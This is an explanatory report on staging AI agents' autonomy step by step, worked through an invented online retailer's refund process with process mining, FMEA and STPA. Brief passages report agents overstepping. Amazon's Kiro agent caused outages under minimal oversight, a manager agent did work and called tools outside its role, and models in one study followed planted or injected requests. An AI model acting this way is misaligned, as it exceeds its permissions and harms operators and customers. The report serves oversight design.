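# Graduated autonomy for AI agents: rating the cost of errors at each process step and staging the rollout

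## What graduated autonomy means

Graduated autonomy means letting an AI system act alone on one part of an organisation's process at a time. How much the system may do alone in each part depends on how much harm an error there would do and on the evidence of how often the system makes one. The practice mostly concerns AI agents, which are systems that run on a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) and can also look things up, change records and move money.

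A company that connects an agent to its customer database has to decide what the agent may do there. According to AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, most teams choose either full access or read-only. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a platform for building agents, so its claim about "most teams" deserves some caution. An agent with full access can do damage before anyone notices. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that Amazon engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes with minimal oversight, and that those changes triggered multiple outages. A read-only agent can break very little, but people still have to carry out every action themselves. AWS calls the difference between what an agent could do and what its operator trusts it to do the "trust gap".

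### Agents, tools and process steps

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that people apply it to systems that call a tool, pursue an objective through many stages, or adapt their behaviour over time. They compare OpenAI's definition of agents, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, systems whose language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

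If independence makes something an agent, a system that must ask a clerk before every payment barely qualifies, which leaves no range of autonomy to divide into stages. Anthropic's definition depends on who chooses the next step and leaves open how much the system may do without permission. This report therefore uses "agent" to mean a language model that chooses its own sequence of actions and tools to reach a goal. A program whose ordinary code fixes the sequence and calls a model for one output along the way is not an agent in this sense, though someone still has to decide how much it may do unsupervised.

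A tool is a function that the agent can call to pull information from an outside source (for example, to look up an order) or to push information to it (for example, to issue a payment). Most of the danger comes from pushing information.

A process step is one unit of work with its own input, its own output and an identifiable effect on records, money or people. Permission should attach to steps. To explain how researchers measure consistency, Lassiter and Bent imagine an agent that handles returns for an online shop. On some runs it confirms that the item has arrived, restocks it and refunds the customer; on others it only pays the refund. A general permission to "handle returns" would cover both cases, including refunds paid without checking that the item had arrived. Permission for the refund step alone, with confirmation of arrival as a required input, would cover only refunds for items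 confirmed to have arrived.

### Autonomy as a design decision

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It treats this as a choice separate from capability, which is how well the agent performs its tasks. A mediocre agent that works alone on simple, well-scoped tasks therefore has more autonomy than a highly capable one that must consult its user before each action.

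They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which for software depends heavily on the available tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it may run all day without supervision. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* makes a similar distinction for security teams between what an agent may do with data and how independently it does it. An agent that can write but needs approval differs from one that can only read but runs on its own. Read-only access limits an agent's tools, but an agent that combs through every customer file overnight with nobody watching is still highly autonomous. The usual choice between full access and read-only therefore sets an agent's permissions without settling how much supervision it gets.

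In practice, people adjust an agent's autonomy as they use it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's public programming interface and its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code was working alone for longer, and the analysis suggests that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Anthropic sells these models, and coding is a relatively safe place to experiment because developers can usually undo changes. Still, if the finding holds, users' decisions often limit these agents.

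Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy by the role that remains for the user. To isolate the effect of the design, they use the same model, tools, computer and request at every level. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

- Operator (level 1): the user plans and drives the work. The agent suggests search queries or completes a line of code.
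- Collaborator (level 2): user and agent divide a shared plan between them, and the user can take over any part of it at any time.
- Consultant (level 3): the agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences. The user can comment or pause the work but may have no way to take control.
- Approver (level 4): the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on a consequential action.
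- Observer (level 5): the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

These sketches of possible designs show that the same agent can operate at any of the five levels. They are less suited to a business process, because the "user" in this scheme is whoever makes the initial request. In a refund process, that would be the customer, but an employee should check the payment.

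The scheme also gives one level to a whole agent. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given environment. To find that level, testers would run the agent on benchmark tasks without help, then gradually add human involvement until it passes a chosen accuracy threshold. This usefully measures how much help the agent needs, but a single threshold counts all mistakes equally. One error in a hundred might be acceptable in routine letters to customers but not in decisions to close their accounts.

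### From undersea vehicles to single steps

The idea of levels is much older than language models. People usually trace it to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. The prevailing view at the time was that a system was either automated or it wasn't, much like the two settings that AWS complains about. Sheridan and Verplank instead proposed a scale of ten levels, from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the machine performs the entire task without assistance or direction. In between, the authority to decide passes gradually from the human to the machine.

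Engineers of that period were already giving computers control of parts of a task. An operator using an experimental manipulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could record the motions for taking a nut off a bolt and let the computer repeat them. The program returned control as soon as the nut came free, and the operator could interrupt it at any time by pressing a stop button or pulling the control stick.

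A single scale is poorly suited to describing a system whose autonomy differs between tasks. Suppose a vehicle collects and interprets sonar readings by itself but moves its arm only on a human command. It would rate near the top of the scale for handling sonar data and near the bottom for moving its arm, and an engineer couldn't tell from the average which tasks it does by itself.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split automation into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each function can have its own level of automation, instead of one level for the whole system. Their model is meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They also warn that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can create new coordination demands. This matters a good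 deal for any scheme with human reviewers, because checking refunds proposed by a machine is a different job from deciding refunds.

Setting autonomy by process step applies the same idea to office work but divides the work differently. A single step, such as paying a refund, involves all four functions, since the system has to fetch the details, interpret them, choose to pay and then pay. Both approaches set autonomy separately for each part instead of assigning one level to the whole. Commercial products have begun to do this too. GeekWire's *Amazon unveils new AI agents trying to thread the needle* describes AWS Continuum, a security agent that starts in a supervised "learn mode" and acts alone only as customers permit it, category by category.

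### The four autonomy levels

For a process step, four levels are enough to describe most of the choices an organisation faces.

| Autonomy level | What the system does | What people do | What limits the harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Receives live cases and records what it would do | Decide every case themselves | The proposal has no effect |
| Approval mode | Proposes an action | Approve or reject each proposal before it takes effect | The reviewer has to notice the error |
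| Limited autonomy | Acts alone within caps on value, volume or case type | Handle cases outside the caps and review the rest afterwards | The caps bound the damage until review |
| Unattended operation | Acts alone on all cases of the step | Audit a sample | The audit has to find the error in time |

The four functions described by Parasuraman and colleagues make the differences between the levels clearer. In shadow mode, the system gathers information, analyses it and selects an action, but doesn't carry it out. In approval mode, the system also carries out the action, but only after a person approves it. At the two higher levels, the system performs all four functions without waiting for approval, and people review its actions afterwards.

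Approval mode gives the agent less autonomy than the similarly named "approver" level of Feng and colleagues. In approval mode, a person judges every proposal at the step, which Feng and colleagues would class as low autonomy. Their approver hears from the agent only at obstacles and consequential actions, and the agent does everything else without asking. Unattended operation resembles their observer level, but where an observer can only switch the agent off, the organisation can also correct individual cases and lower the step's level.

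Shadow mode differs from read-only access. Staff may act on a read-only agent's answers, so its errors can reach customers. Shadow mode prevents this and records what the system would have done alongside what people actually did.

Moving a step to a higher level is a promotion and moving it to a lower one is a demotion. Both have to be possible. A step that has reached limited autonomy may have to go back to approval mode after a change in the model, the returns policy or the mix of cases. AWS's scheme also provides for movement in both directions.

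### An invented example: the refund process

The worked example is an online retailer that handles refunds in eight steps, though few cases pass through all of them. The company, its process and all its figures are invented.

| Step | Input | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | The customer's message | Opens a case with an order number and a reason |
| Check eligibility | The case, the order and the returns policy | Marks the case eligible, ineligible or unclear |
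| Investigate exceptions | Unclear cases, delivery records, past orders | Settles whether a refund is due |
| Set the amount | Price paid, condition of the goods | Enters a figure on the case |
| Pay | The figure and the payment details | Sends money to the customer |
| Write to the customer | The outcome of the case | Tells the customer what will happen |
| Flag suspected fraud | The pattern of the customer's claims | Puts a warning on the customer's record |
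| Close the account | A fraud flag and the account history | Shuts the customer out |

The last two have different effects, though they look like a single act and a hurried designer might well combine them. A mistaken flag stays on an internal record, where an employee can remove it, but a mistaken closure affects the customer immediately.

The retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a month, averaging $60 each. If it granted every request, it would pay out $600,000 a month. An employee who costs $40 an hour needs three minutes to review a case, so each review costs $2. Reviewing every case takes 500 hours a month, roughly the hours of three full-time employees, and costs $20,000. This covers one review of each case as a whole, and separate sign-off at every step would cost more.

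Given these figures, the two usual settings, full access and read-only access, look crude. Full access saves the $20,000 but exposes up to $600,000 in payments and every account closure to the system's errors. Read-only access avoids that exposure, but employees still have to make every payment and write every letter.

How the payment step handles a customer's returned $60 kettle depends on the system's level of autonomy. In shadow mode, the system records that it would pay $60, and an employee decides the case without using that record. In approval mode, the employee sees the proposed payment and releases it. Under limited autonomy with a $100 cap, the system pays at once and someone reviews the payment later, while a claim for a $140 coffee machine still goes to an employee. In unattended operation, the system pays both claims, and an auditor might never review either. Each of the other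 seven steps can have its own level of autonomy. For example, the retailer could let the system write routine letters unattended while keeping the decision to close an account in shadow mode.

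## Finding the steps: what process mining shows and misses

The invented retailer's managers would describe the refund process as the eight steps listed above, but employees may skip one, repeat another, or do something nobody wrote down. Before setting autonomy levels, the retailer needs to know which steps exist in practice. Process mining is a family of techniques for finding those steps in the records that business software keeps. In *Process Mining*, the computer scientist Wil van der Aalst traces the research back to the late 1990s and says thousands of organisations use it.

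### From a table of events to a graph

Process mining starts with an event log, a table of what happened in past cases. Each row needs a case number, an activity and a time (van der Aalst, 2019, *A practitioner's guide to process mining*). Other columns, such as the employee or the cost, are optional. Here are ten invented rows from the retailer's log, where case 101 is the $60 kettle.

| Case | Activity | Time | Employee |
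|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Read the request | 09:02 | Ana |
| 102 | Read the request | 09:05 | Ben |
| 101 | Check eligibility | 09:10 | Ana |
| 103 | Read the request | 09:12 | Ana |
| 103 | Pay | 09:14 | Ana |
| 102 | Check eligibility | 09:20 | Ben |
| 101 | Set the amount | 09:21 | Ana |
| 102 | Write to the customer | 09:26 | Ben |
| 101 | Pay | 09:30 | Chris |
| 101 | Write to the customer | 09:31 | Chris |

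To turn the rows into a graph, an analyst sorts them by case and then by time, and counts how often one activity immediately follows another in the same case.

| Activity | Next activity | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Check eligibility | 2 |
| Read the request | Pay | 1 |
| Check eligibility | Set the amount | 1 |
| Check eligibility | Write to the customer | 1 |
| Set the amount | Pay | 1 |
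| Pay | Write to the customer | 1 |

A directly-follows graph shows these counts with a box for each activity and an arrow for each row. Most commercial tools draw this graph first. Three cases are enough to produce an arrow from reading a request straight to paying it, which the managers wouldn't have drawn.

These graphs get crowded quickly, so the tools let users hide rare activities, but this can distort what remains. Van der Aalst gives an example with 1,000 cases. In half of them, activity A leads to B after a day and B leads to C a day later, while in the other half A leads directly to C after ten days. C therefore always follows A, after six days on average. But when he hid B, a leading tool drew an arrow from A to C with a count of only 500 and a delay of ten days. Hiding rare activities is also a problem for an organisation setting autonomy levels, because a rare activity may be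 the most harmful one. An account closure that happens a few times a month would be among the first boxes to disappear from the retailer's graph.

### Variants and conformance

A variant is a distinct path through the process. The three cases above follow three different variants. Over an invented month of 10,000 requests, the retailer's log might look like this:

| Path | Cases |
|---|---|
| Read, check, set the amount, pay, write | 7,200 |
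| Read, check, write (refused) | 1,000 |
| Read, check, investigate, set the amount, pay, write | 700 |
| Read, check, set the amount, pay, write, then a second amount, payment and letter | 400 |
| Read, check, investigate, write (refused) | 300 |
| Read, pay | 150 |
| All other paths, including fraud flags and account closures | 250 |

The retailer can now count how often its steps occur. At least 1,000 cases, or 10%, need an investigation. Another 4% go through rework because someone got the amount wrong the first time. The listed paths contain 8,850 payments for 8,450 refunded customers, so some customers received more than one payment. A system that took over the payment step would have to distinguish a legitimate second payment from an accidental duplicate.

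This uneven distribution is typical. Van der Aalst writes that 20% of the variants often account for 80% of the cases, and that the remaining cases often cause most of the compliance and performance problems. A system that handles the retailer's two most common paths would cover 82% of requests and could look nearly finished without having processed an investigation or an account closure.

Even a tidy process can produce many variants. Van der Aalst simulated one with seven activities, and 10,000 cases produced 1,159 variants, the most common of which occurred only 96 times. Some of the activities could happen in any order, and every ordering counted as a separate variant. Before calling a variant an exception, an analyst should check whether it differs from others in what happened or only in the order.

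Conformance checking compares the recorded behaviour with the intended process. *Process Mining Meets Visual Analytics* (2022) describes the leading technique, alignment. For each case, the software searches for the path through the intended process that best fits the recorded events. It adds a penalty for every recorded event that isn't on that path and every required event that is missing from the log.

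Case 103, where Ana read the request and paid it two minutes later, shows the limits of this method. If every mismatch counts as one point, the case scores three whether or not the customer was entitled to a refund. If they were, the eligibility check, the amount and the letter are missing. If they weren't, the check and the letter are missing and the payment shouldn't be there. The software can therefore flag the case, but it can't distinguish sloppy record-keeping from money paid in error. There are 150 cases like this a month, averaging $60 each, so $9,000 a month is paid with no recorded check. Somebody should look into those payments before a system learns from these cases.

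### The rule behind a branch

Where a path divides, a person or system made a choice, and decision mining tries to recover the rule behind it from the data on each case. One common method is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that sorts cases by outcome. Van der Aalst specifies that the tree should use only data available at the time of the choice. For refunds, this might include the price, the days since delivery and the customer's past orders, but it would exclude a warehouse scan from the following week, even if that scan predicted the outcome perfectly.

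In the listed paths, 7,600 cases go from the retailer's eligibility branch to a refund, 1,000 to a refusal and 1,000 to an investigation. Suppose the decision tree shows that staff accept returns within 30 days, or within 45 days for customers with more than twenty past orders, and refuse later ones. The returns policy mentions only the 30-day limit, so the 45-day limit is an unwritten rule, and the retailer has to decide whether to adopt it or stop it.

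The branch after an investigation is harder to predict. Staff pay 700 of those cases and refuse 300, so always guessing "pay" would be right 70% of the time. Suppose the best decision tree is right 72% of the time. The recorded data then explain almost nothing about these decisions. Employees are either using information that isn't in the log or exercising judgment, so it would be risky to assume that a system with the same data could take over.

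Decision mining also depends on having found the branch, and *Generating Time-Based Label Refinements to Discover More Precise Process Models* (2017) points out that the real decision points may not appear in a process model that is too permissive. Because rules also change, *An End-to-End Approach for Online Decision Mining and Decision Drift Analysis* (2023) proposes mining decisions continuously and watching for a fall in a rule's accuracy, new or missing data fields, and shifts in how many cases take each branch. If the retailer shortened its returns window before Christmas, a decision tree trained on the summer's cases would still apply the old window in January.

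### What leaves no trace

Van der Aalst warns that an event log contains only examples of behaviour and is probably incomplete. Some gaps are easy to predict. Ana may have checked case 103 with the customer by phone and got her supervisor's agreement in person, but the log would look the same if she had done neither. Warehouse workers may also record damaged returns in a shared spreadsheet that staff consult before setting an amount. The log would show the amount but not the spreadsheet, so an agent designed from the log would set amounts without consulting it.

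Systems record the reasons for decisions even less often. Most record that an employee refused a refund, and perhaps a code from a drop-down menu, but rarely why the employee refused it. The easiest way to find out is probably to take a few cases from each unusual path back to the people who handled them and ask.

Even a complete log would record only what staff did, which may have been wrong. If staff have been refusing valid claims from customers who write in poor English, decision mining may recover that pattern, and a system built to match past decisions would repeat it. Any test that replays past cases and scores a system on its agreement with staff has the same problem.

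### Map first, or start with one task?

A sceptical manager could say that process mapping delays trying a system on real work, which is the only thing that teaches a team much. The objection has some force. Van der Aalst writes in a lecture slide that data extraction often takes 80% of the time, and that different questions need different extractions. A company that tries to map everything could spend a year on database queries.

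For *Agentic Business Process Management*, Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who work on business processes and automation. Interviewees suggested starting with simple tasks and increasing autonomy as trust grew, with more freedom in low-risk areas and human oversight for critical decisions. Their advice is close to graduated autonomy, but it is weak evidence that the approach works, because only 10 of the 22 were familiar with the term "agentic AI" and none had practical experience with it. Most also came from selected multinational companies.

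Without a map, the team has to guess which task to start with. The retailer's staff might well suggest investigations, because they are the most tedious part of the job. Routine letters would be a far better choice, because investigations make up a tenth of the volume and follow no rule that the data can reveal. A simple count of the activities and paths in the log is enough to show this.

The objection holds against a company-wide mapping programme, but I don't think it holds against a map of one process. In *Want to do a process mining project*, van der Aalst suggests checking whether the events have a case number, an activity name and a timestamp, and whether you can sketch the process you expect to find. If both are true, a team can map one process from one or two systems without mapping the rest of the company. If not, the team may do better to start with a single low-harm task in shadow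 mode and record the missing events as it goes.

### Frames and mixed processes

Researchers in business process management, the field that includes process mining, have begun to ask how organisations should govern agents that choose their own steps. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani et al., 2026), a manifesto by 18 researchers from universities and companies, proposes "framed autonomy", in which an agent may decide how to reach its goal within a set of rules and restrictions called a frame.

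They distinguish operational frames, which specify how to do the work, from normative frames, which specify what an agent must or must not do. Their example is a student assignment that arrives after the deadline. In an operational frame, the agent's instructions are to look up the student, record the details in a database and send an email. A normative frame could replace all three instructions with a ban on deleting the rejected assignment without informing the student. The agent could then send the email and update the database in either order. For the retailer, a normative frame might forbid any refund before the warehouse confirms that the item has arrived.

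A frame limits where an agent can go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often the agent does. An agent could wait for the warehouse every time and still refund $600 for a $60 kettle, so the retailer would need both a frame around the payment step and an autonomy level for it.

The manifesto treats how to write frames as an open research problem. One suggestion is to infer the rules from the records of well-behaved agents, but then someone has to decide which agents behaved well. If the retailer learned its frame from past cases without examining them, the 45-day exception for regular customers could become official policy by accident. The manifesto sets out a research agenda and calls for empirical work to test its assumptions.

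*Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) describes a pyramid with process mining as its base, consisting of discovery, conformance checking and variant analysis. Prediction and recommendation form the next layer, and agents are at the top. This is a position paper based on a keynote talk, so its claim that agents need the lower layers is a design argument not supported by an experiment.

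Their continuum from human-driven to autonomous processes is more useful for setting autonomy by step. They draw it as a triangle with people, fixed rules and AI agents at the corners, and ask separately who carries out each activity and who directs the whole process. For example, a detective can direct an investigation while software searches criminal records by fixed rules and an agent looks for patterns in digital evidence.

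### Mining an agent's own record

Once an agent takes over part of a process, the old process map may no longer be accurate, because the agent chooses its own sequence of actions. Its operator can mine the log of those actions too. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) calls this "agent log mining" and lists finding abnormal behaviour and diagnosing failures among its uses.

A tool call already has a name and a time, like a row in an event log, but the turns of a conversation need activity labels before they can be mined. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to label each turn, so that differently worded requests for confirmation count as the same activity. The workflow graph is built from these labels, so labeling errors carry over into it.

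In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) built a calculator from three agents: one to break up expressions, one to calculate, and a manager that was only supposed to delegate. They ran it 290 times on the same sum, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, and turned the tool calls into an event log. The calculating agent sometimes called a tool for evaluating parentheses, although the original sum had none, because the language model had added them. More seriously, the manager did arithmetic itself in most runs.

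The researchers then gave the manager an explicitly empty list of tools, but it still made some tool calls. All the calls came from the calculating agent only after the researchers also rewrote the task and the manager's description in stricter terms. The same method would let the retailer check whether an agent meant only to propose refunds ever calls the payment tool.

Even 290 runs can miss a rare path. Fournier and colleagues calculate that you need more than 298 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a path at least once if it occurs in 1% of runs. The formula is (1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05, where p is the share of runs in which the path occurs and n is the number of runs. For a path that occurs once in a thousand runs, it gives roughly 3,000. These figures hold only if the runs resemble the work the agent will face. Repeating one sum is weak evidence of how an agent will handle a month of varied refund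 requests.

*Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) examined something closer to a business process, a simulated coffee shop run by four agents. Workshop participants placed orders, producing 371 cases. Conformance checking found that the ordering agent had left out the step that calculates the total. In one group of similar orders, the barista agent estimated the preparation time in 13 cases and skipped the estimate in 4. When the researchers asked 18 practitioners which insights were most valuable, 78% chose the variants, ahead of performance and compliance. The researchers work at SAP, which sells process mining software. They also deliberately induced some of the failures, so the study doesn't show how often agents deviate in ordinary use.

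Some models don't provide a record of their reasoning. In those cases, Vu and colleagues can detect that an agent deviated but not why, which is the same difficulty the retailer has with Ana.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds directly-follows graphs from agents' records and uses them to predict failures and stop runs early. But an action doesn't necessarily depend on the one before it. An agent may look up a delivery and then a returns policy without using the first result in the second search.

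*TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) accepts a dependency between two calls only if the later call uses a value that could only have come from the earlier one. In a test on 15,775 known dependencies in computer-generated travel dialogues, an automated version of this rule found about 94% of them, and about 93% of the dependencies it identified were real. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was about 0.94, compared with 0.71 for assuming that each call depends on the one before.

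Their system uses such dependencies to turn repeated agent runs into mostly fixed workflows. For a task that requests money through the payment app Venmo, it cut 34 observed calls to 11. The resulting workflow passed 15 of 21 checks on examples that weren't used to build it. The failures came from a case that needed a branch missing from the earlier runs, and the workflow escalated that case instead of acting. For a second task, involving Spotify and the to-do app Todoist, the system stopped without producing a workflow because the recorded runs didn't determine what an irreversible action should be.

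## Rating the consequence of a wrong action

When it reached an irreversible action, El Yadouni and Li's system stopped instead of guessing. A retailer that plans to let an agent act alone needs to know in advance which steps call for such caution, so it has to rate the consequence of an error at each step, meaning the harm that follows if a wrong action takes effect.

### The four parts of consequence

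Severity is how much harm a wrong action does in a single case. In the retailer's invented figures, a wrong refund costs $60 and a wrongly closed account costs $1,500, so one wrong closure does as much harm as 25 wrong refunds.

Reversibility is how completely someone can undo an action, and how much effort and money that takes. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever took the action can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The retailer's staff can remove a fraud flag themselves, but to recover a mistaken refund they have to ask the customer to send the money back, however good the records are.

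*POLAR* (2026) describes a way to score an action's reversibility from 0 to 1. An action that can be undone exactly scores 1, one whose effects can only be compensated for scores somewhere in between, and an irreversible one scores 0. Some actions keep their score only while a condition holds. For example, cancelling an order might work only until the parcel leaves the warehouse.

Ease of detection is how soon and how reliably someone notices the error after the action takes effect. For example, customers have more reason to complain when they receive too little than when they receive too much.

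The number of cases affected is how many go wrong before anyone notices. It is at most the number of cases per day multiplied by the days until discovery. The retailer handles 10,000 requests a month, or about 333 a day, so a fault that affects every request and goes unnoticed for three days reaches about 1,000 cases. A single action can also affect many records at once. A delete command, for example, is far more dangerous without a filter, so *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) rates each request to a tool by its details as well as by the tool's name.

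Likelihood is separate from consequence and measures how often the system makes the error. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, so ten wrong refunds a month at $60 each cost $600 a month. The retailer can work out most of the consequence from its own process before an agent handles any cases, but it needs evidence from the agent's work to estimate the likelihood.

A team rating the consequences of errors can't assume that an agent will be more careful when more is at stake. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports tests of 16 models with planted requests. When the request came from someone other than the author of the task, agents carried it out in 45.9% of runs if the result was reversible and in 44.8% if it moved money or credentials. They followed injected instructions in 16.4% and 12.2% of runs, respectively. These rates come from deliberate traps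 and don't predict errors in ordinary refunds, but they give little reason to expect a much lower error rate at the payment step just because it handles money.

### How each refund step can go wrong

An omission can do as much harm as a wrong action. If an agent fails to pay a customer the $60 they are owed, the customer loses $60. Omissions are also harder for a reviewer to catch, because there is no proposal to reject.

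| Step | Wrong action | Needed action omitted | Right action at the wrong time or on the wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Records a broken kettle as a change of mind | Opens no case | Opens the case on another customer's order |
| Check eligibility | Accepts a return that breaks the policy | Leaves the case unmarked, so it stalls | Decides before the warehouse confirms arrival |
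| Investigate exceptions | Rejects a true claim | Never picks up the unclear case | Relies on the delivery record of a different parcel |
| Set the amount | Enters $160 for a $60 kettle | Leaves out the delivery charge | Copies the price of another item in the order |
| Pay | Pays a claim that staff refused | Sends no money | Pays twice, or pays the wrong person |
| Write to the customer | Announces a refusal when the refund went through | Sends nothing | Writes before the decision is final |
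| Flag suspected fraud | Flags an honest customer | Misses a repeat offender | Flags someone with the same name |
| Close the account | Shuts out an honest customer | Leaves a proven fraudster's account open | Closes the account while a refund is pending |

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have a standard method for working through a list like this. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) dates from 1949 and first appeared in a US military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, and hospitals now use it too, according to Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*. For a process, it works roughly like this:

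1. A team from several departments draws the process and writes down what each step is meant to do.
2. For each step, the team names the failure mode (what goes wrong), its cause and its effect.
3. It records the existing measures that prevent the cause or detect the failure.
4. It rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10. A high detection score means that the failure is hard to detect.
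5. It multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and deals with the highest numbers first.
6. It gives each improvement an owner and a due date, then rates the failure again afterwards.

The retailer's team might produce these two rows:

| Failure mode | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes an honest customer's account | The system confuses two customers | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
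| Pays a refund twice | The payment service times out and the system tries again | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |

The two failures get the same priority, although one is severe and rare and the other is mild and common. Because the ratings are multiplied, a high rating for occurrence or detection can make up for a low rating for severity. In a starker example from Barsalou, a threat to life rated 10, 6 and 2 scores 120, and so does a barely noticeable defect rated 2, 6 and 10.

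The ratings are also ranks, not amounts. The wrong closure's severity of 9 is three times the refund's 3, but its $1,500 cost is 25 times the refund's $60. If the retailer improved its detection rating for wrong closures from 5 to 2, their risk priority number would fall from 90 to 36, well below that of the double payments, but each closure that went undetected would still do $1,500 of harm.

### Action priorities and risk matrices

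The car industry has since replaced the number. The US Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG, 2019) announced a joint handbook with its German counterpart, the VDA. The handbook uses "action priorities" instead. A table assigns each combination of ratings a high, medium or low priority, giving the most weight to severity and the least to detection. A high priority requires an improvement or a written justification for not making one. A medium priority should have one or the other, and a low priority requires neither. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another FMEA standard, also introduced the method.

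In the version of the table that Barsalou reproduces, the wrong closure gets a medium priority and the double payment a low one. He also compared the two methods on 10,000 simulated sets of ratings, using a risk priority number of 100 as the threshold for action. He recommends against such thresholds in practice. The threshold would have missed 249 high-priority failures and flagged 625 low-priority ones for action. He combined the ratings at random, so the proportions in a real process would differ.

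Action priorities are an improvement, but they still mix likelihood with consequence. An occurrence rating of 1 produces a low priority even when severity is 10. That may be reasonable for a machine with years of records, but for an agent that has never handled a live case, a 1 is a guess, and account closures would need no further attention because of it. The retailer should therefore leave occurrence out of its first rating and measure it later, in shadow mode.

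The table is also a kind of risk matrix, a grid that converts bands of frequency and severity into a priority. Cox (2008) analyzed these grids mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating or rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

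A small invented matrix can produce both errors. Suppose the retailer calls an error frequent if it happens at least 50 times a month, and severe if it costs at least $1,000. The retailer rates an error red if it is both, amber if it is only one, and green if it is neither.

| Error | Cases a month | Monthly loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | 49 | $2,940 | Green |
| Wrong closure | 1 | $1,500 | Amber |
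| Wrong closure | 40 | $60,000 | Amber |

The matrix ranks a $1,500 loss above a $2,940 loss and gives the $1,500 loss the same rating as a $60,000 one. The retailer's more severe errors tend to be less frequent, and Cox warns that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than chance when risks follow that pattern.

He also notes that the ratings are subjective, so two people may rate the same risk in opposite ways. Waghmare and Sufi found similar disagreement when Sufi, with help from an AI system, reviewed the reversibility classes of 148 tools. His ratings matched the existing ones for only 75 tools and were higher for 67. Some of the differences depended on whether outsiders would see the change and who could carry out the recovery. Sufi mostly approved AI-suggested ratings in batches, so the review doesn't measure how well independent people would agree, but managers could easily disagree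 on the same questions.

Julian Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices as an aid to discussion, and he thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. A retailer could use a matrix to help its managers discuss risks, but it would do better to record consequences in dollars, days and numbers of cases wherever it can estimate them.

### STPA: starting from unsafe actions

FMEA takes one part of a system at a time and asks how it could fail. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in *STPA Handbook* that this misses accidents in which every part works as designed. In one of their examples, a car rental company in coastal Washington state fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's motion set off the devices. No part of any car had failed, but the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks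 arrived.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses an organisation wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Analysts then map who or what controls each part of the process and what feedback each controller receives. Next, they list the unsafe control actions, those that would lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Finally, they look for scenarios that could cause these unsafe actions.

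Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

- The controller doesn't provide it when the situation requires it.
- The controller provides it when it shouldn't, or provides the wrong amount.
- It comes too early, too late or out of order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

The duration of an action's effects is easy to overlook in office work. For example, a fraud flag that was justified when it was added may still be on the customer's record three years later.

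The context matters as much as the action. Closing an account is sometimes right, but it is unsafe while the customer is waiting for a refund. Once the team has written down that context, it can write a rule that forbids closures while a refund is pending.

STPA also requires analysts to list unsafe actions even where a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work. The retailer should likewise rate each consequence as if there were no safeguard. For example, it should rate a wrong payment as if no employee approved payments, because the rating is meant to help decide whether that approval is necessary.

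The method takes work. Leveson and Thomas claim that it costs much less than older methods and finds everything those methods find, but they are promoting it and cite workshop presentations as support. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 20 control actions can generate 80 unsafe actions and 320 loss scenarios. At the same ratios, the eight refund steps would generate 32 unsafe actions and 128 scenarios, which a small team could probably manage.

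### FMEA and STPA for AI agents

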